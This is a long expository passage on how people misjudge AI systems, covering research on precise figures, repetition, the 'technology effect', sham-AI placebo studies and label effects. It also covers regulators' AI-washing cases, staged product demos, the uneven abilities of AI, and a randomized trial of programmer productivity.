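Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take precision as a sign of confidence. Someone who says that a river is 2,611 kilometres long seems surer than someone who says 2,600. The inference is often reasonable, because people who are guessing tend to round. But a precise number can therefore trigger the confidence heuristic even when the speaker never claims to be certain.

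That report was short, but research on negotiation supports its finding, at least for amateurs. In five experiments with 1,320 people, Loschelder and colleagues (2016) found that more precise opening prices influenced amateurs more. Experts were most influenced by moderately precise prices. They took an excessively precise price as a sign of incompetence, unless the seller gave reasons for it.

A figure can be precise without being well supported. Multiplying the 80% chances for each step in the accounting scenario above gives 32.768%, but the digits after the decimal point come from the multiplication, not from evidence about accountants. The 80% was only a rough guess, and if 75% or 85% would have seemed just as reasonable for each step, the answer could be anywhere from 24% to 44%.

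Measured figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a law firm tries its new software on 50 old contracts and the software handles 47 correctly. The firm can truthfully report 94.0% accuracy, but a result from only 50 contracts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 98%, even if the contracts were typical of the firm's work.

A well-supported figure may also be uninformative without a comparison. Correll and colleagues truthfully told some participants that the bar-exam system was 93.7% accurate. Simply predicting that everybody would pass would have been more accurate, at 94.8%. However, the accuracy statistics did not seem to impress people much. The group that saw them without the charts and profiles agreed with the system no more than the first group did, although with 27 people in the group, the study could have missed a small effect.

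Precise numbers are sometimes justified. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding more than 888,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. A forecaster with such a record may therefore have good reason to say 63% instead of 60%, but a laboratory head or critic without one probably doesn't.

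Precision also makes a forecast easier to check, which is useful. "An AI system will pass this exam by 30 June 2029" is less likely to be true than "an AI system will pass it around the end of the decade", since it allows less time and less room for argument, but it may sound better informed. The forecaster deserves credit for making a forecast that can be checked, but the exact date is no evidence that the forecast is right.

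### Repetition

People find a statement more believable if they have come across it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people judged whether statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" were true. Two and four weeks later, they judged a mix of new and repeated statements, and rated the repeated ones as more valid, whether or not they were true.

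The usual explanation for why repetition persuades is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that ease and truth often go together in ordinary life, so this habit would be sensible most of the time. They showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, but the second exposure raised it most and later ones added less and less.

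The effect of repetition on belief is well established. Henderson, Simons and Barr submitted their plans for *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) for review before collecting any data, which makes it hard to hide a disappointing result. On a seven-point scale of truth, their 567 participants rated repeated statements 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. The effect was still there after a month, though much smaller.

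Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They too found signs that weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, close to the lower figures from a meta-analysis of studies up to 2006. It varied a lot with the circumstances:

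| Circumstances | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| People judged the statement's truth when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| A cue indicated at first exposure that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The 0.10 is small enough that the true effect could be zero, and the negative figure means that people believed repeated statements less than new ones. By contrast, a general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference. The repetition effect was no weaker when a statement was reworded without changing its meaning. This matters for predictions about AI, which are rarely repeated word for word.

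Knowing the right answer doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repeating false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made them seem truer even to people who knew that the skirt is a kilt. The review *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* also lists the effect as occurring for both known and unknown information. Repetition had a similar effect on contested beliefs in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), where it made sceptical claims about the climate more believable even to people who accept climate science.

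But repetition mostly has a small effect on how true people rate a claim. It doesn't convince people who know what a kilt is that it is a sari, and Ye and colleagues note that it doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Repetition should matter most for claims that listeners find plausible and can't check, which for most people include many claims about what AI will be able to do in ten years. An engineer who knows that a vendor's claim is exaggerated may still find it a little more believable after hearing it at five conferences.

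Davies and Roy-Stang apply the illusory truth effect to AI in a 2025 article on human biases and AI safety. They argue that people who see many headlines about AI destroying humanity may come to believe in the danger whatever the evidence, and that people who keep hearing from companies that AI products are safe may come to believe that. They did not test this with an experiment. The same would apply to "AI is just hype", which is short and easy to repeat.

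If claims about AI behave like the headlines in Ye and colleagues' analysis, repetition will shift each person's belief only slightly. The shift could be larger outside the laboratory for two reasons. Most experiments repeat a statement three times or fewer, while someone who follows technology news may see the same prediction every week for years. Readers skimming the news also seldom ask whether a headline is true, so they are more like the participants who only read the statements, among whom the effect was 0.47.

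## Do people give products extra credit for being called AI?

A supplier of contract-reading software might make its product more attractive just by calling it AI. If buyers expect more from the product when it is called "AI software" than when it is called a search tool, they are giving it extra credit for the name.

In *The Technology Effect*, Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) argue for a broader bias of this kind, in which people expect a plan to succeed because it involves technology. Successful technologies change daily life and stay in view, while failed ones usually change nothing and are soon forgotten. Because people mostly see the successes, they may come to associate technology itself with success. The researchers called the resulting optimism the technology effect and tested it in three studies, all with students and none specifically about AI.

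### Investing in technology

For the first study, the researchers chose six industries that other students had rated as high-tech, such as nanotechnology and semiconductors, and six that they had rated as much less high-tech, such as restaurants and insurance. The two sets had similar reputations, and their shares had returned almost the same amount in the previous year (8.15% and 8.04%).

Sixty-three students then made six investment decisions each. In each one, they divided an imaginary $100,000 between a savings certificate that paid 5% and shares in one industry. The shares had an average expected return of 6.5%, and the possible returns and their probabilities were the same for every industry. Students put 43.2% of the money into shares when the industry was high-tech and 38.7% when it wasn't.

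They also saw a graph of past share prices. Half saw a steep rise, and the other half saw a nearly flat line.

| Past growth in share price | Money put into high-tech shares | Money put into other shares |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% a year | 46.1% | 38.4% |
| About 3.5% a year | 40.5% | 38.9% |

Students clearly preferred technology only when the graphs showed past success, though the graphs' effect was only just statistically significant. In a second sample, the other 84 of the study's 147 students divided a sum among five high-tech and five other industries, and gave the high-tech ones 60%.

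These choices show a preference, but they don't show that the students made a costly mistake. The shares had a higher expected return than the certificate, so students who put the extra 4.6% into high-tech shares could expect to earn about $69 more, according to the figures they were given. They may also have doubted those figures, or thought that other investors' excitement about technology would push up the price.

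The second study was designed partly to rule out this last explanation. 143 students imagined working for a mining company and asked for a share of next year's supply of thorium, a metal. Each was supposedly in a group of five. If the group asked for more than the mine produced, nobody got anything. Otherwise each person received candy in proportion to their request. A student who expected the others to be carried away by a new technology should have asked for less.

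The supply had either a 20% or a 50% chance of exceeding a guaranteed minimum. Some students read that any increase would depend on solar technology, which was fairly familiar to students. Others read that it would depend on swarm robotics, which was not familiar, and others that it would depend only on the unpredictability of mining.

| What an increase depended on | Average request at a 20% chance | Average request at a 50% chance |
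|---|---|---|
| Swarm robotics | 14.6 units | 25.7 units |
| Solar technology | 15.9 units | 17.5 units |
| Unpredictability of mining | 17.2 units | 17.4 units |

Requests were much higher only when the technology was unfamiliar (swarm robotics) and the chance of success was 50%. Solar technology made no clear difference, and neither did swarm robotics when the chance was 20%. Clark and colleagues concluded that signs of high performance trigger the technology effect and that unfamiliarity strengthens it.

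The evidence about unfamiliarity is weak. Averaged across both odds, students asked for 20.1 units with swarm robotics and 16.7 with solar technology. Clark and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance is about 10%. The finding that the effect depended on the odds is firmer, but it comes from only about 24 students in each of the six groups and a single unfamiliar technology. Robots also have a more obvious use in a mine than solar panels do, so familiarity may not explain the difference.

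It is also unclear which students were making the mistake. A rise from 20% to 50% is a good reason to ask for more, and only the students who read about robots clearly did so. In the first study, students responded to the price graphs only for high-tech shares. Technology may have made them too optimistic when the signs were good, or made them pay attention to numbers that the others ignored.

### Associating technology with success

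The third study used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words into categories. In one part, a student presses one key for words about technology or success, and another for words about non-technology or failure. In another part, technology shares a key with failure. If the student is faster when technology shares a key with success, researchers infer that the student associates technology with success.

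Sixty students took a test that used industries, such as robotics and trucking, and 53 of them then took one that used products, such as lasers and hammers. In the first test, 58 of the 60 responded faster when technology was paired with success, as did 49 of the 53 in the second. The average effects (0.68 and 0.53) were medium-sized by the usual standards for these tests.

Psychologists disagree about what implicit association tests measure. Defenders think the tests reveal automatic associations that influence behaviour. Critics say the scores predict an individual's behaviour poorly and may reflect what a person knows about common attitudes rather than what they believe. For example, a student who thinks most technology companies are overpriced might still quickly pair "satellite" with "triumph" because she has heard the two together all her life.

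The choice of words also affects the results, because the tests only compare technology with something else. The non-technology products included soap, a ruler and a brick, which few people associate with triumph or disaster. The success words included "advancement", which people often use about technology, but the failure words included "malfunction", which should have had the opposite effect. The tests were also separate from the investment and mining studies, so they can't show that the association caused anyone's choices.

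The three studies are some evidence that technology can make students more optimistic when other signs are good, but weak evidence for a general bias. The samples were small, the decisions were artificial, and Clark and colleagues themselves question how well findings from students apply to real decisions.

### Help from an AI that wasn't there

Other researchers have studied expectations of AI directly by telling people that an AI system is helping them when there isn't one. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea from drug trials, in which patients given a dummy pill may feel better because they expect to.

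In the first experiment, people had 45 seconds to unscramble each of 20 words. One group was told they would get no help. A second was told that a system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third was told that an AI system would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty so that they performed at their best. In reality neither system did anything, and all three groups got the same puzzles.

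The analysis included 255 people. Those who believed that the system responded to mistakes had higher expectations for their own performance than people without help, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. The groups' actual performance did not clearly differ either. They solved 71.1% (mistakes), 67.6% (webcam) and 70.6% (no help) of the puzzles.

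In the second experiment, 75 people each tried 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam system and 40 without it. This time they expected to do better with the system, and afterwards they still thought they had. But they solved almost the same number either way.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a bad description would remove this optimism. They told 33 people that an AI system was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress. They told another 31 that it had improved performance and reduced stress. Everyone then did a quick letter-recognition task, 200 times with the system supposedly on and 200 times with it off. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the system adapt the task to their stress, but again nothing adapted.

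People expected to do better with the AI no matter which description they had read. The table compares their estimates with their results in this experiment and in the second one by Kosch and colleagues.

| Correct answers | With the sham AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, expected (out of 40) | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Word puzzles, actual (out of 40) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters, people's own estimates (out of 200) | 142 | 130 |
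| Letters, actual (out of 200) | 180 | 179 |

(The letter estimates combine those people made before the task and after it. The actual letter scores leave out six people, mostly because they had performed very poorly or missed many answers.)

In the word-puzzle experiment, the average prediction of performance with the imaginary AI was almost exactly right, but people underestimated how well they would do on their own. In the letter task they underestimated themselves in both conditions, but by more when they thought the AI was off. So people can overrate what an AI system adds without being too optimistic about the final result.

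People did perform slightly better in the letter experiment when the sham AI was switched on. They were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%, and responded about 7 milliseconds faster. Practice had a larger effect, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first. Kloft and colleagues attribute the improvement with the sham AI to expectations. But only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the rest gained at least as much speed, which would be surprising if belief caused the gain.

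Kosch and colleagues found no average improvement, though people who expected the AI to help them more also tended to do better with it. The correlation was weak (0.28), and it may not mean that optimism helped. People gave their predictions just before each set of puzzles, so someone who had warmed up on the first set might both expect to solve more of the second and do so.

### Did people ignore the warning?

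People may have expected help from a supposedly harmful AI because they hadn't taken in the warning. To check this, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people online. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, while the others could continue even if they answered incorrectly.

Participants who could continue without showing that they understood the warning expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to show that they understood it expected fewer than 3 more, a difference that could be due to chance. But they still expected to be faster with the AI and to do slightly better overall (4.59 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference). Careless reading therefore explains some of the optimism, but apparently not all of it.

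Some of these people may have had a sensible reason to doubt the warning. Developers seldom set out to build an assistant that makes people worse at a task, and a participant might assume that the researchers had improved it since the bad results. But the warning that performance fell was the only specific evidence people had about this system.

None of these experiments shows how much the word "AI" itself raises people's expectations. They compared a helpful-sounding system with no system, or a system that was on with one that was off. If a researcher tells people that a program will adjust puzzles to suit them, they have some reason to expect an easier time, whatever the program is called. In the first word-puzzle experiment, participants were more clearly optimistic about the simple rule based on mistakes than about the more sophisticated system that supposedly read faces. A direct test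 would be to describe the same program as "AI" to half the participants and as "a computer program" to the other half.

The experiments do show that a user's good opinion of an AI system can be poor evidence that it works, since people gave good opinions of systems that did nothing. (Users' estimates of how much time a *working* system saves them are a separate matter.)

### When the label puts buyers off

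In other experiments, calling a product AI made people less willing to buy it. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of “Artificial Intelligence (AI)” technology*, compared descriptions of various products and services. They surveyed more than 1,000 American adults and consistently found that products described as using AI were less popular, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). The researchers attribute this to lower emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people feel relying on the product. The effect was stronger for products that people saw as risky.

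At first sight this contradicts the technology effect. But Fortune (2024) reports that the descriptions people saw were "AI-powered" and "high tech". Both advertise technology, so the experiments show that people liked AI less than another flattering label, and they leave open whether people liked it less than no label at all. Suppose shoppers would give a plain vacuum cleaner 50 points out of 100, an "AI-powered" one 55 and a "high tech" one 60. Replacing "high tech" with "AI-powered" would lower the score by 5 points, even though both labels helped. (These scores are invented.)

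Gursoy and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about luxury hotels and other hospitality services. In Washington State University's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, they recommend that businesses use terms like "high-tech" or "advanced technology" instead of mentioning AI. The advice assumes that customers will still give technology some credit if it is called something else. Customers would also know less about what they are buying.

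Buyers may also dislike the label for reasons other than doubt about whether AI can do the job. A tourist could believe that an AI system designs excellent teapots and still want one designed by a local potter. *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* (Kim, Shin and Shin, 2026) found that tourists' doubts about authenticity helped explain how AI design affected their intention to buy. Signs that somebody had verified the product reduced these doubts. Kloft and colleagues also mention a study by Ragot and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as machine-made than when it was labelled as human-made.

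Whether calling something AI helps or hurts it probably depends on several things. The sham-AI experiments compared AI with no help, the question was how well people would perform, and little was at stake if the system failed. In the shopping experiments, people decided whether to buy a product described either as AI or in some other attractive way, and some of the products could do real harm. An AI that misjudges a word puzzle wastes 45 seconds, but one that misreads a medical scan could kill someone. People can reasonably expect both systems to be good and still accept only the first.

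This explanation fits the results, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. To test it, researchers would need to vary the label, the alternative and the risk within one experiment, and measure both what people expect and what they buy. People's stated choices may also differ from their actual purchases when the AI version is cheaper or works better.

Marking a product down because of its label can be as much a mistake as marking it up. If the contract-reading software finds 95% of risky clauses in a fair test, that figure is the same whether the product is labelled "AI", "high tech" or nothing at all. The label can still be relevant when buyers can learn something they care about from it, such as who designed the product or what might happen to their data.

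### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

AI washing is when companies exaggerate or invent the AI in a product, or what that AI can do. Workado, an Arizona company, shows how a true figure can mislead when used in an advertisement.

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and for about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or sometimes 98.3%. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built nor tested the AI model behind the tool. Two students in Norway had created the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use.

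The students had trained the model to distinguish summaries of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their Hugging Face page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives its accuracy on research abstracts as 98.2%. But Workado sold its tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The FTC alleged that Workado had applied the figure for academic text to everything else.

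The students had also published tests on non-academic text, with much worse results. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that independent testing had found an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content, and an official described the product as no better than a coin toss. The testing was independent of Workado, though not of the students who made the model. According to the more precise figures in the complaint, the model detected 53.2% of AI-written non-academic texts, and its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic texts was 74.5%.

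Suppose a magazine uses the detector to check 1,000 articles, 100 by AI systems and 900 by people. If the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, we can work out how many of the articles it flags as AI-written really are.

| Accuracy on AI articles | Accuracy on human articles | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98 | 18 | 98 of 116 (84%) |
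| 53% | 53% | 53 | 423 | 53 of 476 (11%) |

If the detector is 98% accurate, about five in six of the magazine's accusations are right, compared with about one in nine if it is 53% accurate. Accusing writers at random would be right almost as often as the 53% detector, since 10% of the articles are by AI. Even at the advertised 98%, the magazine would wrongly accuse 18 people, because the detector checks many more human articles than AI ones.

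The second row, however, is based on the assumption that the detector was just as bad at recognizing human writing, and the figures in the complaint suggest it was better. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector must have recognized about 95.8% of the human ones, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then flag 53 AI articles and about 38 human ones, so 58% of its flags would be correct. That is still far worse than advertised, but the magazine's main problem would be missed AI articles, not hundreds of falsely accused writers.

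A well-supported answer to "How accurate is it?" was therefore not enough for a buyer, who also needed to know what kind of writing the test had used, how often the detector missed AI text, and how often it flagged human writing as AI. The buyer could have learned much of this from the students' published results, but only after finding out whose model it was.

In August 2025 the FTC voted 3 to 0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence for them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the agreement as settling alleged violations. No court ruled on the allegations, but the students' test results are public.

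### Promises to replace workers

Air AI sold business coaching together with what it called "conversational AI". The FTC sued the company and its owners in August 2025. It alleges that they claimed the product could replace human customer service staff, told customers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, and made false promises about refunds.

The FTC's proposed settlement would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. It includes an $18 million judgment, but most of that would be suspended because they couldn't pay it. The $50,000 they would pay is therefore not a measure of how much customers lost.

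Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by saying the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC said the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

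Workado's alleged exaggeration was about accuracy, Air AI's was mainly about money, and Presto's was about how much of the work people still did. A customer could have discovered Workado's by testing a few dozen sample texts. Presto's was harder to detect, because a driver who gets the right burger can't tell whether a machine or a person in another country took the order.

### What enforcement cases leave out

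These cases show that companies make claims about AI that regulators consider false or unsupported, but not how common such claims are. Three cases would suggest a common problem if regulators had checked 10 companies at random, but not if they had picked the worst 3 out of 10,000. Regulators choose cases for many reasons, including customer complaints, the money involved and the chance of winning. They may miss false claims that nobody reports, and they have no reason to list the products that worked as advertised.

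A rise in the number of cases could mean that companies are exaggerating more or that lawyers are looking harder. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has the agency's lawyers looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Testing a random sample of advertised AI products, including those nobody has complained about, would give a better estimate of how common exaggeration is.

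We also can't tell from these cases why buyers believed the claims. Workado's customers may have trusted AI, been impressed by an exact figure, or assumed that a company would test its product before advertising it. Air AI's customers heard promises of quick earnings and a refund, and the FTC says that the sellers used high-pressure tactics. Many might have bought the same coaching without any AI. Researchers could separate these reasons by showing people otherwise identical advertisements with and without the word "AI", the exact figure or the refund.

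Enforcement cases can also reveal when people overrate AI products, but not when they underrate them. The FTC can act against a seller who falsely claims that a detector is 98% accurate, but not against a columnist who says that no detector will ever work. If the columnist's readers turn down a tool that would have helped them, no regulator will record their mistake.

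## What can people judge from watching or using an AI system?

A buyer who distrusts advertisements can watch a product at work or try it out. Suppose a partner at a law firm sees contract-reading software find a subtle conflict between two clauses in a long merger agreement. She can fairly conclude that the software can do that. She may also conclude that it won't copy the wrong date into a summary, because any lawyer who could spot the conflict could copy a date. The second conclusion is riskier because it assumes skills go together in software as they do in lawyers.

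### From one performance to a general ability

The assumption is usually sound for people. Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others. Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong and half are weak. The strong ones solve 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while the weak ones solve 70% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones. An employer who knows nothing else about an applicant should expect them to solve 84% of easy problems and about 28% of hard ones.

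If the applicant then solves a hard problem, the odds that they are strong become 10:1, and the employer should expect 95% success on easy problems. If they instead fail an easy one, the odds that they are weak become 15:1, and expected success on hard problems drops to 8%. (The figures are invented.) The employer can learn a lot from a single result because the same underlying ability affects both kinds of problem.

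AI systems have a less even mix of strengths than people do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) notes that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Language models take in text as tokens rather than letters, so spelling can be harder for them than for a child. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", and it can mislead even skilled users. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, did worse than those without it on a task that was beyond the model, though it did well on tasks that seemed similar.

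### Expecting a machine to be good at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how evenly people expect an AI system to perform across topics. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the actual scores. The researchers had picked language models that scored roughly as well as people in each topic, so the AI's performance was no more uneven than people's.

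People who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback only partly corrected this, and by the last set participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Participants also expected an AI system's scores in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's. Those with a weak AI system lowered their estimates in all four topics after the first round, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low. As a result, they underrated the AI where it was strong and overrated it where it was weak. They noticed some differences between topics, but not enough of them.

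These participants expected the AI to be more uniform than a person, so they weren't simply treating it like one. The finding comes from one trivia task in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots, so it may not describe today's users.

### When "hard for people" is a poor guide

Dreyfuss and Raux studied a different mistake, which is to assume that whatever people find hard will also be hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, but did no better on the problems that people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

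Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. The link between difficulty and expected performance was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers, so they made some allowance for ChatGPT being a machine, but not enough. Much like the employer judging the applicant, they raised their expectations more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

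To see whether this led to bad decisions, the researchers set up a choice between a human and an AI system on two kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Human success | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Easier for people | 78% | 66% |
| Harder for people | 23% | 66% |

Participants chose a human or an AI to solve each of 60 problems, 30 of an easier kind and 30 of a harder kind, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose again for ten more problems of each kind. The best plan is to use people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones, which gives 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. But someone who believes that whoever is better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones will use the AI for everything, as 34% of participants who saw a human-like version of the AI did.

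That mistake lowered their scores by only 1.2 correct answers on average. Refusing to use the AI at all would have lowered them by 4.3, because people were so bad at the harder problems. In this experiment, a person who stopped using the AI after seeing it fail at something easy would have lost more correct answers than one who trusted it too much.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered many more subjects, using 18,972 judgements of how a model's answer to one question changed people's expectations about its answer to another. People saw most random pairs of questions as unrelated, so the answer to one didn't change their expectations about the other. Their expectations changed more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A program trained on the judgements estimated the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong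 answer and 32% after a right one.

They give an example of how a better model can do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three types. If she realizes that the first model can do only arithmetic, she gives it just those ten questions and it gets them all right. If she assumes that the second can do all mathematics, she gives it all thirty and it gets ten wrong. The second model still gives her twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

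Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users relied on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst when they relied only on answers they were 99% sure were right. However, the gap at 99% was small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the expectations came from the trained program rather than from people using these models. The study shows how a more capable model could mislead careful users, but not how often this happens.

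### How one silly mistake can hide real ability

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how parents react to different kinds of mistake by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot could instead explain where to install one, or it could recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might easily give the first and would hardly ever give the second.

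The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents some of Dewey's real mistakes. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated just as useless. The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance 80% more than the humanlike ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw humanlike ones. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot, roughly 6 (1.3%) in the first and 15 (3.3%) in the second.

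Yet Dewey was mostly accurate, and a large majority of its answers earned high ratings for usefulness. A strange mistake may also do less harm than a plausible one, since a parent who wants a car seat will notice that the answer is about baby food. People make the same inference when they say that a language model can't do serious mathematics because it can't count the letters in a word. That would be reasonable to infer about a student, but a language model needs a separate test for each ability.

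### Demonstrations

When people infer a general ability from one performance, a company can exploit this by choosing which performance they see. Suppose a robot manages a task one time in ten. If its makers film twenty attempts, they have an 88% chance of getting at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), and they can publish only a success. A robot that never fails would produce the same video. By the rule for updating on an assertion, the video multiplies the odds that the robot is the reliable one, rather than the one that usually fails, by only 1.14 (1/0.88). Success in a single live attempt would multiply them by 10 (1/0.1).

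Critics can use the same method. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, someone who asks it twenty questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to post online. Like the robot video, the post shows that a result is possible but not how often it happens.

In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself. A Tesla executive later testified that the car had followed a route the company mapped in advance, and that drivers had to take control during test runs. Viewers who assumed the car could do the same on any road had no way of knowing this.

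Even a demonstration can mislead viewers if it has been edited. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone while watching them draw a duck. Google stated that it had shortened the answers and removed delays, and later confirmed that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Gemini could recognize the pictures, but the video made it look as if it could also follow live video and speech.

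### Systems that seem human

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that isn't human, can strengthen the assumption that an AI system's abilities are related in the same way as a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in the experiment with the two kinds of mathematics problem. One version of the AI had a name and typed out its answers as if at a keyboard, and the instructions described it as actively doing things. The other version was an impersonal "black box". People given the black box were less likely to use the AI for everything (15% instead of 34%) and more likely to choose the best plan (73% instead of 55%). Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

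People may also expect AI to share human preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had people make decisions, such as whether to take risks or share money, and then predict what GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had, but they projected their own choices onto other people about as much, so this tendency isn't specific to AI.

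### Can users tell how much time a tool saves?

It is hard to know how much time a tool saves, even for someone who has used it for months and seems better placed to judge it than someone who has watched a video. They would need to know how long the same work would have taken without the tool, and people usually do each piece of work only once. Randomized trials get around this by letting chance decide who uses the tool, or for which tasks.

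Early trials found that AI saved programmers a lot of time. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the most repeated productivity figure is that programmers work 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. GitHub's own researchers got this figure by having 95 programmers build a simple web server in a two-hour exercise. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut the time taken by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

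In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic web server is not typical programming work and probably resembles much of what the AI learned from. Their trial at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used real work instead. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 improvements they wanted to make to large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task, and they recorded their hours.

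The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025. The table applies the average results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

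The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. Because there were so few programmers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Their misjudgement is more certain than the slowdown, because even if the slowdown was only 2%, their later estimate was 22 percentage points too optimistic.

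The 19% comes mainly from hours the programmers recorded themselves, so their own records contradicted their impression. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it. Screen recordings showed that AI reduced the share of time they spent writing code and looking things up, but added time spent writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

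Users can also underestimate how much AI helps them, as people using Copilot did in a controlled experiment described in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026). Becker and colleagues warned against treating their result as a general judgement of AI. Their programmers knew the code extremely well, so the AI had less to add, and the researchers thought better models might soon speed up even this kind of work.

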